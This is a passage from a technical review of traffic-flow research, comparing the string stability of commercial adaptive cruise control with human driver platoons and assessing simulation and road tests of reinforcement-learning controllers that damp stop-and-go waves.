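In the example, lengthening the time gap from 1.5 to 2 seconds makes the line string stable and gives the follower another 12.5 metres in which to stop. However, the larger gap may also attract more cut-ins. If a five-metre car moves into the middle of the 52-metre gap at the same speed, the follower is left with 23.5 metres, and its formula gives braking of about 2.9 metres per second squared. With the 1.5-second setting, the same manoeuvre would leave 17 metres and result in braking of 2.2. The longer setting therefore leaves the follower more room after a cut-in but passes a larger disturbance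 to the cars behind.

Kerner's 2-second ACC setting made breakdown at the on-ramp more likely than the 1.3-second setting did, even though it would raise the stability sum from 1.03 to 1.8 if k₁ and k₂ stayed the same. Another reason for doubt is that a longer time gap lowered the amount of noise needed to start waves in the companion study, although it also slowed all the cars on a ring with a fixed number of them.

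## Human platoons compared with adaptive cruise control

On the ring road, human drivers produced jams without any outside cause. Zhou, Jin and colleagues nevertheless argued in June 2026 that a line of human drivers damps small disturbances, while commercial ACC turns them into stop-and-go waves. If that is right, the third premise is better supported than the ring road suggests, because a controller that matched human traffic would improve on the ACC people already use. Their main evidence about human driving comes from the platoon experiment near Hefei, also the source of the earlier example of a driver whose gap doubled at a steady speed.

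### Twenty-five cars in single file

Jiang and colleagues ran the experiment on 19 January 2013, on a suburban road with no traffic lights. The first driver held a set speed, and the other 24 drove as they normally would, without overtaking. Satellite receivers recorded each car's position to within a metre and its speed to within 1 km/h, ten times a second. *On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2015) lists 35 runs in two series, and the cars were in a different order in each series. Most leader speeds were between 20 and 60 km/h, and in two runs the leader slowed to about 7 km/h.

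Speed variation grew along the line of cars. The speeds of the rear cars swung by more than 20 km/h behind leaders driving at 15 to 50 km/h. Some of the rear cars occasionally stopped when the leader drove at 15 km/h, and they stopped repeatedly when it drove at 7 km/h.

The standard deviation of speed rose almost linearly from car to car when the leader was slow. At higher speeds, each additional car added less variation than the one before. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) found the same slowing growth in American experiments and in a 12-car Chinese one, whether the drivers had instructions to drive normally or to catch up.

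In simulations with the IDM and other models that have one equilibrium gap per speed, the growth accelerated along the line, the opposite of the measured pattern. The 2D-IDM, in which the time gap changes, reproduced the measured growth well. But in 2015 Jiang and colleagues also reproduced it by modeling drivers who ignore the gap as long as it stays within limits, so the growth pattern does not distinguish between the two accounts either.

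*On the role of speed adaptation and spacing indifference in traffic instability* (2016) explains the bend by the accumulation of random errors. If every driver copies the speed of the car ahead with an independent random error of standard deviation σ, the variance of the nth follower's speed is n × σ², and its standard deviation is σ × √n. The 24th follower's speed then has a standard deviation 4.9 times that of the first follower's, although no driver amplifies the speed changes of the car ahead. Growing variation behind a steady leader therefore does not prove string instability.

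### The critical speed

Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental and Empirical Investigations of Traffic Flow Instability*, report a critical speed between 30 and 40 km/h (about 8 to 11 metres per second) in a later experiment with 51 cars. Above it, the standard deviation of speed hardly changed along most of the line, whereas a √n curve keeps rising. They consider traffic above this speed likely to be stable. Below it, traffic was unstable and could form jams. Recordings from the Nanjing airport highway also pointed to a critical speed, though the 30 to 40 km/h range applies to the drivers in the experiment.

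A plateau appears if drivers pass on slightly less variation than they receive. If each driver passes on 95% of the deviation of the car ahead and adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, the total standard deviation levels off at about 3.2σ as the line gets longer. The plateau is the best evidence in these experiments that human drivers damp disturbances, and it appears only above the critical speed.

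### Field tests of commercial cruise control

The best-known tests of ACC took place at higher speeds. For *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving with seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They fitted the cruise-control law from the first section, with a sensor delay added, to each car model at its shortest and longest gap settings. All 14 fits were string unstable. Even without the delay, their stability sums are 0.15 to 0.45, far below the threshold of 1.

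Seven identical cars, on the shortest setting, then followed a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car slowed more than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and the driver took over. The fitted model had predicted a minimum of about 34 mph, so it understated the instability of the real cars.

Disturbances grow much faster at a short gap setting than at a long one. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues tested a 2015 luxury electric car whose fitted time gaps were 0.52 seconds at the short setting and 1.69 seconds at the long one. At the short setting, the worst-case oscillation grows by about 15% per car, which multiplies it by 32 over 24 followers. At the long setting, it grows by 4.5% per car, which multiplies it by about 3 over the same distance down the line. In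 simulation, a line of 15 cars on the long setting reduced a sudden slowdown, which began to grow again only in lines of more than about 30.

European tests gave similar results. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* summarises two track campaigns. At AstaZero in Sweden, five cars from four manufacturers were unstable and took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond. The other campaign used ten cars at ZalaZONE in Hungary. The OpenACC database, which collects recordings from several European campaigns, shows instability at short gap settings and better stability at long ones. On public roads, a Dutch-led team drove seven cars with ACC for almost 500 kilometres and found that lines of more than three or four became unstable enough to risk a collision.

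The review attributes the instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the systems slow to respond. Controllers can be designed differently. In *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022), Zheng, Jiang and colleagues programmed six automated vehicles to keep a 1.5-second time gap behind a leader travelling at 20 or 30 km/h, and oscillations grew only slightly along the line. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) describes a controller that also aims for a constant time gap but limits its reaction to large gap errors, and shows in simulation that it is string stable.

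Most of the track tests are now at least five years old, and the newer evidence is less direct. The 2025 review still concluded that commercial ACC is not string stable, but it relied largely on those tests. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) fitted the IDM to recent recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles. Automated followers were more prone to amplify slow oscillations in most of the conditions examined. This suggests that the problem has persisted since the 2018 models, although the stability result was calculated from the fitted formula, not measured in a line of real vehicles.

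### The case for human variability

Zhou and colleagues compared the Hefei platoon with ACC directly. They took the recorded speed of the human leader and simulated 24 identical ACC cars behind it, using a law fitted to one commercial system. In the run they display, the human platoon showed no organised waves, while the simulated one developed six bands of slow traffic that moved backwards and intensified. They repeated the comparison for four human runs:

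| Scenario | Mean speed, human / ACC (km/h) | Standard deviation of speed, human / ACC (km/h) | Time below 5 km/h, human / ACC | Extra fuel with ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 28.1 / 28.4 | 5.9 / 31.4 | 0.3% / 35.5% | 370% |
| Mild perturbation | 28.7 / 29.6 | 11.6 / 35.1 | 8.6% / 40.5% | 396% |
| Strong perturbation | 44.5 / 44.7 | 26.8 / 47.3 | 15.2% / 36.0% | 331% |
| Repeated stop-and-go | 12.9 / 13.4 | 7.2 / 18.5 | 10.2% / 43.8% | 169% |

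Their explanation starts from how the percentile band of gaps changes with speed. In the OpenACC recordings, both edges of the band rise roughly in a straight line. For human drivers, the lower edge also rises this way, but the upper edge becomes steeper above a certain speed. That speed was between about 14 and 34 km/h for the 11 drivers in the repeated runs, and the NGSIM recordings show a similar bend.

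Zhou and colleagues trace the bend to the distribution of time gaps. They describe each time gap as the sum of a normally distributed part, for routine following, and an exponentially distributed part, for occasional long, cautious gaps. The exponential part gives the distribution a long tail, whose average length depends on speed v in km/h:

tail length = e^(v / 23.7) / (A × v)

Here A is a fitted constant. The tail is shortest at 23.7 km/h and lengthens at lower and higher speeds. They argue that above 23.7 km/h, drivers often have more room than a constant time gap would give them. When the leader slows slightly, drivers can use up the spare room before they need to brake, so the next driver sees a smaller disturbance.

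The formula gives little support for this mechanism at the speeds they measured. Their plotted time-gap distributions cover 9 to 34 km/h. The tail is 42% longer than its minimum at 9 km/h, but only 8% longer at 34 km/h. If long tails stabilised traffic, very slow traffic should be the most stable, but that is when the rear cars at Hefei kept stopping. Zhou and colleagues call the mechanism plausible but did not isolate it, which would require simulating the same drivers with and without the variability.

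There is independent theoretical support for part of the idea. Korbmacher and Tordeux (2026), in *Breaking Behavioral Uniformity in Traffic Flow*, prove that differences in time gap between vehicles help to stabilise a line against very long waves, even if the average time gap stays the same. When drivers respond only to the gap and their own speed, with equal sensitivity, the condition is:

(mean time gap)² + variance of the time gaps ≥ 2 / A₁

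where A₁ is the acceleration gained per metre of gap. The effect is small for realistic differences. With a mean of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5, the left side is 2.5, the same as if every driver kept 1.58 seconds. Drivers who also respond to the leader's speed gain even less. The proof also concerns lasting differences between vehicles, whereas Zhou and colleagues emphasise how each driver's gap varies. Korbmacher and Tordeux themselves describe both human traffic and commercial ACC as string unstable.

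### Problems with the comparison

The simulated ACC cars brake harder than real cars can. Zhou and colleagues limit commanded acceleration to 3 metres per second squared in either direction, but report root-mean-square accelerations (a kind of average that gives extra weight to large values) of 6.19 in the stable scenario and 8.48 under strong perturbation. They attribute the excess to hard braking. Over a whole run, however, speeding up and slowing down must nearly cancel. If no car speeds up at more than 3 metres per second squared, a root-mean-square of 6.19 requires peak braking of at least 6.19² / 3, or 12.8, and one of 8.48 requires at least 24. A car on a dry road can manage about 10. Only the repeated stop-and-go scenario, where the same calculation gives 3.3, requires braking that a real car could achieve.

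The speeds are also suspicious. If no car reverses, a fleet that averages 28.4 km/h with a standard deviation of 31.4 km/h must include cars that exceed 63 km/h. The cruise-control law contains no maximum speed, so a simulated car with a large gap ahead keeps accelerating. A real ACC car would stop accelerating at the speed its driver had set. The fuel figures depend on these oscillations, so the fivefold consumption in the mild scenario is not a credible estimate for real traffic.

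Zhou and colleagues also take their ACC law from two studies by Gunter's group whose test speeds only partly match the scenarios. In the study of seven models, all tests were above 25 mph (40 km/h), and the ACC on four of those models does not work below that speed, whereas three of the four scenarios average less than 30 km/h. The luxury electric car is a better source because its tests went down to 14 km/h, but its two gap settings differ about tenfold in how much they amplify the worst oscillation over 24 followers. One calibrated system cannot represent both settings, let alone all commercial ACC, and Zhou and colleagues say that their fuel and emissions figures are not universal predictions.

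The human platoon had 24 different drivers, so giving all 24 ACC cars the same parameters may also exaggerate the contrast. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli cite earlier work showing that a model with identical drivers can overstate the instability of a mixed line.

The choice of human run also favours the human drivers. The displayed run had a mean leader speed of about 39 km/h, near the top of the range in which Jiang and colleagues place the critical speed. It is called Run 14, but the only Run 14 in the 2015 list has a leader who slows from 15 to 7 km/h, so the numbering must have changed. That list contains four runs with the leader's speedometer at 40 km/h, a true speed of about 38 km/h. *Empirical analysis and simulation of the evolution concavity of traffic oscillations* (2015) shows that speed variation grew differently in each of these runs. One smooth run is therefore weak evidence of how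 people usually drive, even at that speed.

The table contradicts the general claim that human platoons damp disturbances. Under strong perturbation, the human followers' speeds had a standard deviation of 26.8 km/h, and the followers were almost stationary 15% of the time. Zhou and colleagues say their human scenarios extend to "strongly amplified oscillation". Gunter, Janssen and colleagues cite the Hefei and 51-car experiments as examples of phantom jams caused by human driving.

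Real ACC cars have amplified disturbances on test tracks, while human drivers above the critical speed appear to damp them. But none of these studies put a human platoon and an ACC platoon behind the same leader at the same speed, and both of Gunter's teams warned that their results could not show whether ACC was better or worse than human drivers.

### How high the human standard is

At 20 to 30 km/h, "no worse than human" is an easy standard to meet. Swings in speed grow large along a line of human drivers at these speeds, while the programmable vehicles that Zheng and colleagues tested suppressed most of that growth with an ordinary 1.5-second time gap. A much worse controller could match the human drivers and still let stop-and-go waves form.

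Above about 40 km/h, human drivers set a considerably higher standard. If variation levels off along a human platoon, a controller that amplifies slow oscillations by even a few per cent per car will do worse in a long enough platoon. The 2018 cars would probably do worse than human drivers at 50 mph, but the evidence that human variation levels off comes from slower platoons, so a test of human drivers at 50 mph would have to confirm this.

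Speed alone does not determine the standard, because human drivers can travel at the same speed at very different densities. In two Hefei runs with the leader set to 60 km/h, the platoons were 1,121 and 644 metres long, with average spacings of 47 and 27 metres. Jiang and colleagues conclude that speed is a better indicator of instability than density. The cautious first-day drivers on the larger ring are an exception, since their low speeds did not bring larger swings.

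Density also matters because a controller can make traffic more stable by leaving longer gaps, which take up road space. When Zheng and colleagues added human drivers to their six automated vehicles, the stability benefit shrank, and it was no longer significant once humans made up half of the followers. But the line became denser and carried more traffic. A controller that varies its speed less than human drivers do may therefore perform worse than them on flow.

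An assessor who uses human traffic as the standard therefore has to state the speed and flow at which the comparison applies, and compare the controller with every human run recorded under those conditions. The Hefei experiment includes only four human runs at the 40 km/h setting.

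## Testing a learned controller in simulated and real human traffic

Recordings of human platoons are scarce, so comparing a new controller with human traffic requires simulating most of that traffic. The comparison then depends on the fourth premise, that passing in simulation predicts behaviour on the road. Researchers have some direct evidence on this from testing wave-damping controllers in simulators, on a test track and on a motorway near Nashville.

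### A test procedure

Published tests differ in detail, but their main elements fit into five steps:

1. Simulate the traffic with human drivers only. The driver model should reproduce recordings that played no part in its calibration. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, fitted their simulated drivers to the 2008 ring-road experiment and then checked them against the later one on the 314-metre circle.
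2. Replace some of the drivers with the controller, noting how many and where in the line.
3. Disturb the traffic. On an open road, the first car can replay a recorded trajectory or slow down briefly. On a ring, random variation among the simulated drivers may be enough.
4. Repeat with drivers whose parameters vary as they do among real people. Use the same leader, drivers and random numbers with and without the controller, so that any difference comes from the controller.
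5. Compare the result with the human-only run on wave growth, smallest gaps, hard braking and throughput.

Step 4 is hard to do well because the usual calibration methods produce simulated drivers who are too alike. Step 5 needs several measures because a controller can do well on one and badly on another. Shen, Dai and Huang (2025), in *Coordinated Car-following Using Distributed MPC*, score simulated traffic on its average speed and the speed difference between its fastest and slowest cars.

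Suppose 24 cars follow a leader whose speed swings between 18 and 22 metres per second with a period of 40 seconds. The human drivers obey the cruise-control law from the first section, with k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The controller uses the same law, but with k₂ = 0.4 and a time gap of 1.4 seconds. By the gain formula for small disturbances, each human driver enlarges the swing by 0.2% and each controlled car enlarges it by 4.1%.

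| Followers | Mean speed (m/s) | Speed range of the last car (m/s) | Growth of the swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 human | 20 | 17.9–22.1 | 5% |
| 18 human, 6 controlled | 20 | 17.4–22.6 | 32% |
| 24 controlled | 20 | 14.7–25.3 | 163% |

The mean speed is the same in every row because a follower that stayed slower or faster than the leader for long would fall far behind or hit it. The controller looks slightly better on throughput, since its average gap is 2 metres shorter, but it clearly fails on wave growth.

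### How a controller learns to follow

In imitation learning, a neural network receives the same inputs a recorded driver had, such as speed, gap and speed difference, and outputs an acceleration. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to the driver's actual acceleration at each instant. This is the instant-by-instant calibration described earlier, with a more flexible formula.

The usual measure of success is the one-step error, the difference between the predicted and recorded acceleration at the next moment. During training, every input comes from the recording. Once the network controls a car, the car's speed and its gap to the car ahead depend on the network's earlier outputs, so an error changes later inputs.

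In an extreme case, a policy can have a small one-step error and still cause a crash. If a recorded driver's deceleration rises evenly from zero to 1 metre per second squared over two seconds, it changes by 0.05 between measurements taken ten times a second. A policy that repeats the previous acceleration is therefore never wrong by more than 0.05. But if that policy takes over a car cruising at a steady speed, it keeps outputting zero acceleration, and the car drives into a slowing leader. A network can learn part of this shortcut if its inputs include the car's own recent speeds.

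Small errors in the response also affect string stability. With k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and a time gap of 2 seconds, a line of cars damps small disturbances. If an imitation is exact except that its k₂ is 0.35, the stability sum falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and a line of copies amplifies slow swings. Yet at a speed difference of 0.3 metres per second, the two accelerations differ by only 0.045 metres per second squared, which measurement noise can easily hide.

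Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded answers with trial and error. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the cycle. The policy observes part of the traffic and chooses an action, the simulator moves all the cars forward, and a formula gives the policy a reward. The training algorithm changes the policy to increase the expected total:

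total = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Throughout training, the policy's actions affect what it observes next, so a policy that gradually gets itself into bad situations scores badly. This removes the main weakness of imitation learning, but the result depends on the simulated drivers and on what the designers chose to reward.

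### One controlled car on a ring

The best-known physical test used controllers designed by hand. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the Japanese ring-road experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circle. They let a wave form for at least 45 seconds, then changed how one car controlled its speed. A person steered that car throughout.

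In experiment A, an algorithm held a set speed unless the gap became too small. In B, a trained driver did the same by watching the speedometer. In C, an algorithm averaged the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, and drove near that average. The table compares traffic while the wave was present with traffic during the best interval while control was active.

| | Experiment A | Experiment B | Experiment C |
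|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per vehicle-km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Throughput (vehicles/h) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

A single car among about 20 damped the wave in all three experiments. In A, the wave returned when the researchers raised the set speed from 7.5 to 8 metres per second, because the car then caught up with the traffic ahead and had to brake. It also returned after they switched the controller off. In B, a human driver damped the wave without an algorithm, but removed less of the speed variation than the algorithm in A did.

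The evidence on throughput is much weaker. The best interval in A, at 2,085 vehicles an hour, lasted only 55 seconds, and throughput was 1,938 when the researchers later returned to the same set speed. After the controller was off, the all-human traffic carried 2,133, more than in any controlled interval. Measured throughput also didn't drop when the wave appeared. It was 1,809 beforehand and 1,827 while the wave was present, although the cars' start from rest lowered the earlier figure.

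Stern and colleagues told the human drivers in this experiment to concentrate on catching up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the wave themselves. This instruction isolates the effect of the controlled car, but it also makes the human baseline easier to beat. By contrast, *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025) reports that after a course in damping waves, drivers on a closed circuit kept larger and more variable distances and used less fuel, with no significant change in average speed.

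### Reinforcement learning on recorded Interstate 24 trajectories

Researchers at Berkeley then trained a controller in simulation to reproduce the Arizona result (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The next step was to replace the ring with recorded motorway driving.

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a line of cars using trajectories from Interstate 24 near Nashville. The first car replays a recorded trajectory, the learned controller drives the second, and 24 IDM drivers follow. The controller's inputs are its car's speed, the leader's speed, the gap between them, and suggested speeds for the road ahead. During training, it outputs an acceleration once a second.

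The reward consists of four penalties:

- the fuel that the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it use
- the square of the controlled car's acceleration
- any gap outside an allowed range
- the length of the time gap

The weights, which are a matter of judgement, penalise four extra seconds of time gap as much as an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

Two hand-written rules can override the learned network. One brakes the car at 3 metres per second squared when the gap is too short, and the other makes it accelerate when the gap is too long. With both cars at 20 metres per second, the network has control when the gap is between 22 and 120 metres. The controller therefore did not have to learn collision avoidance entirely by itself, and if it never crashes in a test, that is partly because of the braking rule.

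Lichtlé and colleagues trained the policy on four recorded trajectories and tested it on six others, with 200 simulated cars behind each. The table gives the improvement in miles per gallon over a line of IDM drivers. Trajectory 1 is mostly free flow, and trajectory 6 has many stop-and-go waves.

| Trajectory | 4% controlled, one lane | 4% controlled, with lane changes | 10% controlled, one lane | 10% controlled, with lane changes |
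|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.29% | 6.12% | 7.33% | 8.39% |
| 2 | 7.04% | 9.42% | 10.87% | 12.63% |
| 3 | 9.02% | 7.23% | 14.65% | 14.48% |
| 4 | 9.23% | 8.54% | 15.02% | 13.19% |
| 5 | 17.05% | 8.37% | 22.58% | 15.77% |
| 6 | 19.96% | 15.40% | 28.98% | 18.55% |

These percentages are increases in miles per gallon, not reductions in fuel use. On trajectory 6 with lane changes, 15.4% more miles per gallon means 13.3% less fuel, although the paper describes it as a reduction of over 15%. Throughput fell by 5% in that case.

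The leader's trajectory was recorded in real traffic, but the human drivers behind it are simulated. Lichtlé and colleagues chose IDM parameters that make traffic unstable below 18 metres per second, and in the human-only run the simulated drivers created waves that the leader had not started. Part of the saving therefore comes from suppressing waves that the driver model produced. The parameters are a fair way to represent unstable human traffic, but the three Stuttgart drivers ranged from unstable to strongly stable. Running the same test with followers like the third driver would show how much of the saving depends on the chosen instability.

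### The Nashville road test

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 equipped cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that they drove on five days in the week of 14 November. The equipment controlled only speed, so it counts as driver assistance under the SAE scheme, although the project calls the cars automated vehicles.

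A central server worked out target speeds for each stretch of road, and software in each car decided how to follow them. Lee and colleagues explain that the fleet contained three makes of car with different interfaces. The software could command an acceleration on the Toyotas, but could only change the settings of the built-in ACC on the Nissans and Cadillacs. Jang and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of learned controller, one for each type of interface.

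*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of a single car, one of the Toyotas running a hand-written controller. It used the I-24 MOTION roadside cameras to compare traffic ahead of the car with traffic behind it as they passed through one wave. The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² over the 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 m²/s² over the 400 metres behind, which is 52% lower. The standard deviation, the measure used in the ring-road results, was 31% lower.

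The reduction in variance shrank with distance behind the car, from 41% measured over 800 metres to 11% over 1,200 metres. Over 1,400 metres, the variance was 5% higher than ahead of the car. Oscillations began to reappear about 600 metres back. If a congested lane holds 40 cars per kilometre, 600 metres is 24 cars, so about 4% of the cars in the lane would have to be controlled to keep the traffic smooth. Hayat and colleagues expected 1% to 3% in the Nashville test.

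This is evidence that one car can smooth the traffic behind it on an open motorway, but it comes from one wave on one morning. A wave can also weaken on its own as it moves upstream. Hayat and colleagues show that the wave persisted in another lane without a controlled car, which makes this explanation less likely, but they compared the lanes by eye. Calculating the same change in variance for ordinary cars in the other lane would have shown how large a difference can arise by chance.

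The controller did not always operate the car itself, which further complicates attributing the result to it. It could engage only above 20 miles per hour, and a close cut-in or hard braking ahead could switch it off. In slow congestion, the driver therefore had to follow its commands by hand, while a researcher in the passenger seat watched the commands on a computer.

Other figures associated with the project are targets or estimates. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) gives the project's goal as an improvement of at least 10% in motorway energy efficiency, while Shen, Dai and colleagues attribute a similar figure to preliminary simulations. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) derives over 500,000 vehicle trajectories from speeds measured during nine weeks of weekday peak periods on Interstate 24 in 2024. It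 uses them to estimate the potential savings if these real waves had been smoothed.

The benefits can be far larger in simulations where every car cooperates. In the study of coordinated car following, Shen and colleagues report average speeds up to 100% higher than in simulated human traffic at high density. No one has measured a gain close to that in the road tests described here.

### A car that keeps a large gap

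A controller can improve traffic without driving like a person. *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation* (Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train every car on a simulated 220-metre ring. Each car had its own policy, but all had the same reward formula, which favoured a speed of 10 metres per second and a time gap of 1 second.

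In the fastest arrangement that also withstood disturbances, one car kept a much larger gap than the rest, which followed one another closely. When traffic ahead slowed, that car could use up some of its gap before braking, so the slowdown did not continue round the ring.

This can work because, as the previous section explained, unequal time gaps help stabilise a line of cars even if the average gap stays the same. In the simplest case, stability increases with the sum of the squared time gaps. For twenty cars with time gaps of 1 second, that sum is 20. If one car keeps 6 seconds and the other nineteen keep 0.74, the average is still 1 second, but the sum is about 46. Korbmacher and Tordeux prove that, in their linear model, the highest stable flow comes from giving one car all the extra time gap and every other car the shortest gap allowed.

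Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues then tested the arrangement with 20 IDM cars on a 201-metre ring. The table's first four result columns describe the traffic either long after the start or just after it, when the cars began in a jam.

| Comfortable deceleration b (m/s²) | Time gap of the buffer car (s) | Settled mean speed (m/s) | Settled standard deviation of speed (m/s) | Settled smallest gap (m) | Smallest gap in the first 100 s (m) |
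|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 (no buffer) | 3.76 | 1.89 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 4.05 | 0.00 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 1 (no buffer) | 3.70 | 2.08 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3.0 | 6 | 4.02 | 0.55 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 3.0 | 7 | 4.05 | 0.00 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

Once the traffic had settled, a large enough buffer removed the waves, raised the mean speed by 8% to 9% and left more room between the closest cars. The cars without a buffer all kept an ordinary 1-second setting, and they jammed. But a 6-second time gap would fail almost any test of human likeness. Likeness and benefit to traffic are therefore separate results, because an assessor who rejected the buffer car as abnormal would reject a car that improved the traffic.

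The last column is a reason not to treat a benefit to traffic as evidence of safety either. While the initial jam was clearing, the smallest gap with a buffer car was about half to two thirds of the smallest gap without one. It occurred directly ahead of the buffer car, where braking had become harder from one car to the next along the line of close followers.

The benefit also requires the other nineteen cars to close up. When one car opened a large gap and the rest did not close up, traffic could still become stable, but flow fell as the gap grew. In mixed traffic, human drivers may not follow at 0.74 seconds, and drivers in the next lane may move into the large gap.

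### When a pass does not carry over to the road

Reinforcement learning trains a controller towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of how the simulated drivers behave. Lichtlé and colleagues point out that a controller could reduce fuel use and acceleration by stopping or by keeping an unreasonable gap, so they added penalties for gaps. These penalties address the exploits the designers foresaw.

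Simulated drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) react instantly and avoid rear-end crashes by construction, so a controller can brake abruptly in front of them at little risk. In a single-lane simulation, other vehicles also can't cut into a large gap ahead of the controlled vehicle. Lichtlé and colleagues found that their controller saved more energy the larger the gap they allowed. When they added lane changes, the energy savings on trajectory 5 with 4% of vehicles controlled fell from 17.05% to 8.37%. Savings rose on trajectories 1 and 2, so leaving out lane changes does not always overstate the controller's savings.

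Even the version with lane changes was easier than real motorway traffic, because the simulator inserted each new car at a safe distance. On Interstate 24, close cut-ins could switch off Hayat and colleagues' controller. A stricter test would include cut-ins that leave too little room and count how often the controller brakes hard or returns control to the driver.

An assessor can detect a policy that exploits its simulated drivers by training it with one driver model and testing it with others. For example, when the buffer strategy was tested in a second car-following model with one demanding setting, a single buffer car with a 6-second time gap still left a standard deviation in speed of 2.5 metres per second, while three buffer cars with 3-second time gaps removed the waves. Changing the simulated traffic also reversed the order of two planners in the nuPlan results in the first section.

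Adding disturbances during training can help too. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes an experiment on a scaled-down roundabout in which a policy trained with random noise cut travel time by 5% compared with one trained without it. Training against deliberately chosen disturbances worked better still. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) varies the car's mass, drag, engine response and tyre grip, which prepares a policy for a different car but does not replace varying the human drivers.

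Driving simulators allow a test between software-only simulation and the open road, because a real person can respond to the simulated traffic. The Fraunhofer institute ITWM is using one to study how human behaviour and vehicle automation together affect traffic flow, according to *Forschen gegen den Phantomstau* (2026), a release from the German science news service idw.

Results from a ring need particular care when applied to motorways. The controlled car in Arizona could estimate the average speed of all the traffic from its own last lap. This is not possible on a motorway, so the Nashville project relied partly on a commercial data feed that averaged speeds over stretches of about 800 metres and arrived roughly three minutes late. A wave travelling upstream at 10 to 20 km/h moves 500 to 1,000 metres in that time, so it may already have left the stretch where the data show it.

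A ring also keeps the same cars together at the same density, and the controlled car meets the effects of its own driving after one lap. On an open road, cars join and leave, and the controlled car's smoothing does not help the traffic ahead of it. Neither the ring nor the single replayed lane has an on-ramp, where Kerner's simulated ACC vehicles caused traffic breakdowns.

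## Reference drivers for judging collision avoidance

The tests in the previous section measured how controllers affect ordinary traffic, so the fifth premise, that good ordinary following indicates safety when something goes wrong, needs separate support. Regulators and at least one developer look for that support by putting a simulated human, called a reference driver, into the same conflict as the automated vehicle.

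### Why ordinary following is weak evidence

Emergencies are rare in recorded driving. If a model is fitted to a 300-second recording that contains three seconds of hard braking, the other 297 seconds largely determine the fit. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, see the same problem in machine-learned models of human driving. They tested one such model, ADAPT, in a scenario where an oncoming car steers into the driver's lane, and it did not capture how people respond. They suspect that its training data contained too few critical situations and that its learning objective was too simple.

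Creating emergencies from uneventful recordings does not fully solve this. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) found that crashes generated this way can be substantially less severe and less critical than real ones, which distorts estimates of how much a safety system helps.

A model of the average driver can avoid a collision that many real drivers would have. Suppose two cars travel at 25 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the leader brakes hard. If both can brake equally hard, the follower needs 25 metres of gap for every second of delay. A driver with an average response time of, say, one second stops with 5 metres to spare, but anyone who takes longer than 1.2 seconds hits the leader.

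Another difficulty is that the IDM's built-in protection against rear-end crashes assumes unlimited braking. If the IDM were the reference driver, almost every rear-end crash would count as avoidable, including those in which no car could have stopped in time.

### The IDM's safe gap as a standard

The IDM's desired gap, s*, also looks like a ready-made safety standard. Adjenughwure, Tejada and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Calibration and Evaluation of the Intelligent Driver Model*, measured how often real drivers keep to it. They fitted the model to 3,395 stretches of car following filmed by two drones over a Dutch motorway, and to 136 from a driving simulator with 35 participants. They counted a driver as complying at a given instant if the gap was at least s*, the time gap was at least T and the speed was no higher than v₀, using the parameters fitted to that stretch.

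Median compliance was 65% of driving time in the simulator and 55% or 58% on the motorway (the paper gives both figures). Drivers were not necessarily in danger the rest of the time, because an IDM follower at equilibrium keeps a gap only slightly larger than s*. In the earlier example, the equilibrium gap was 34.3 metres and s* was 32, so a driver whose gap varied by 3 metres would regularly fall below s* without being in danger.

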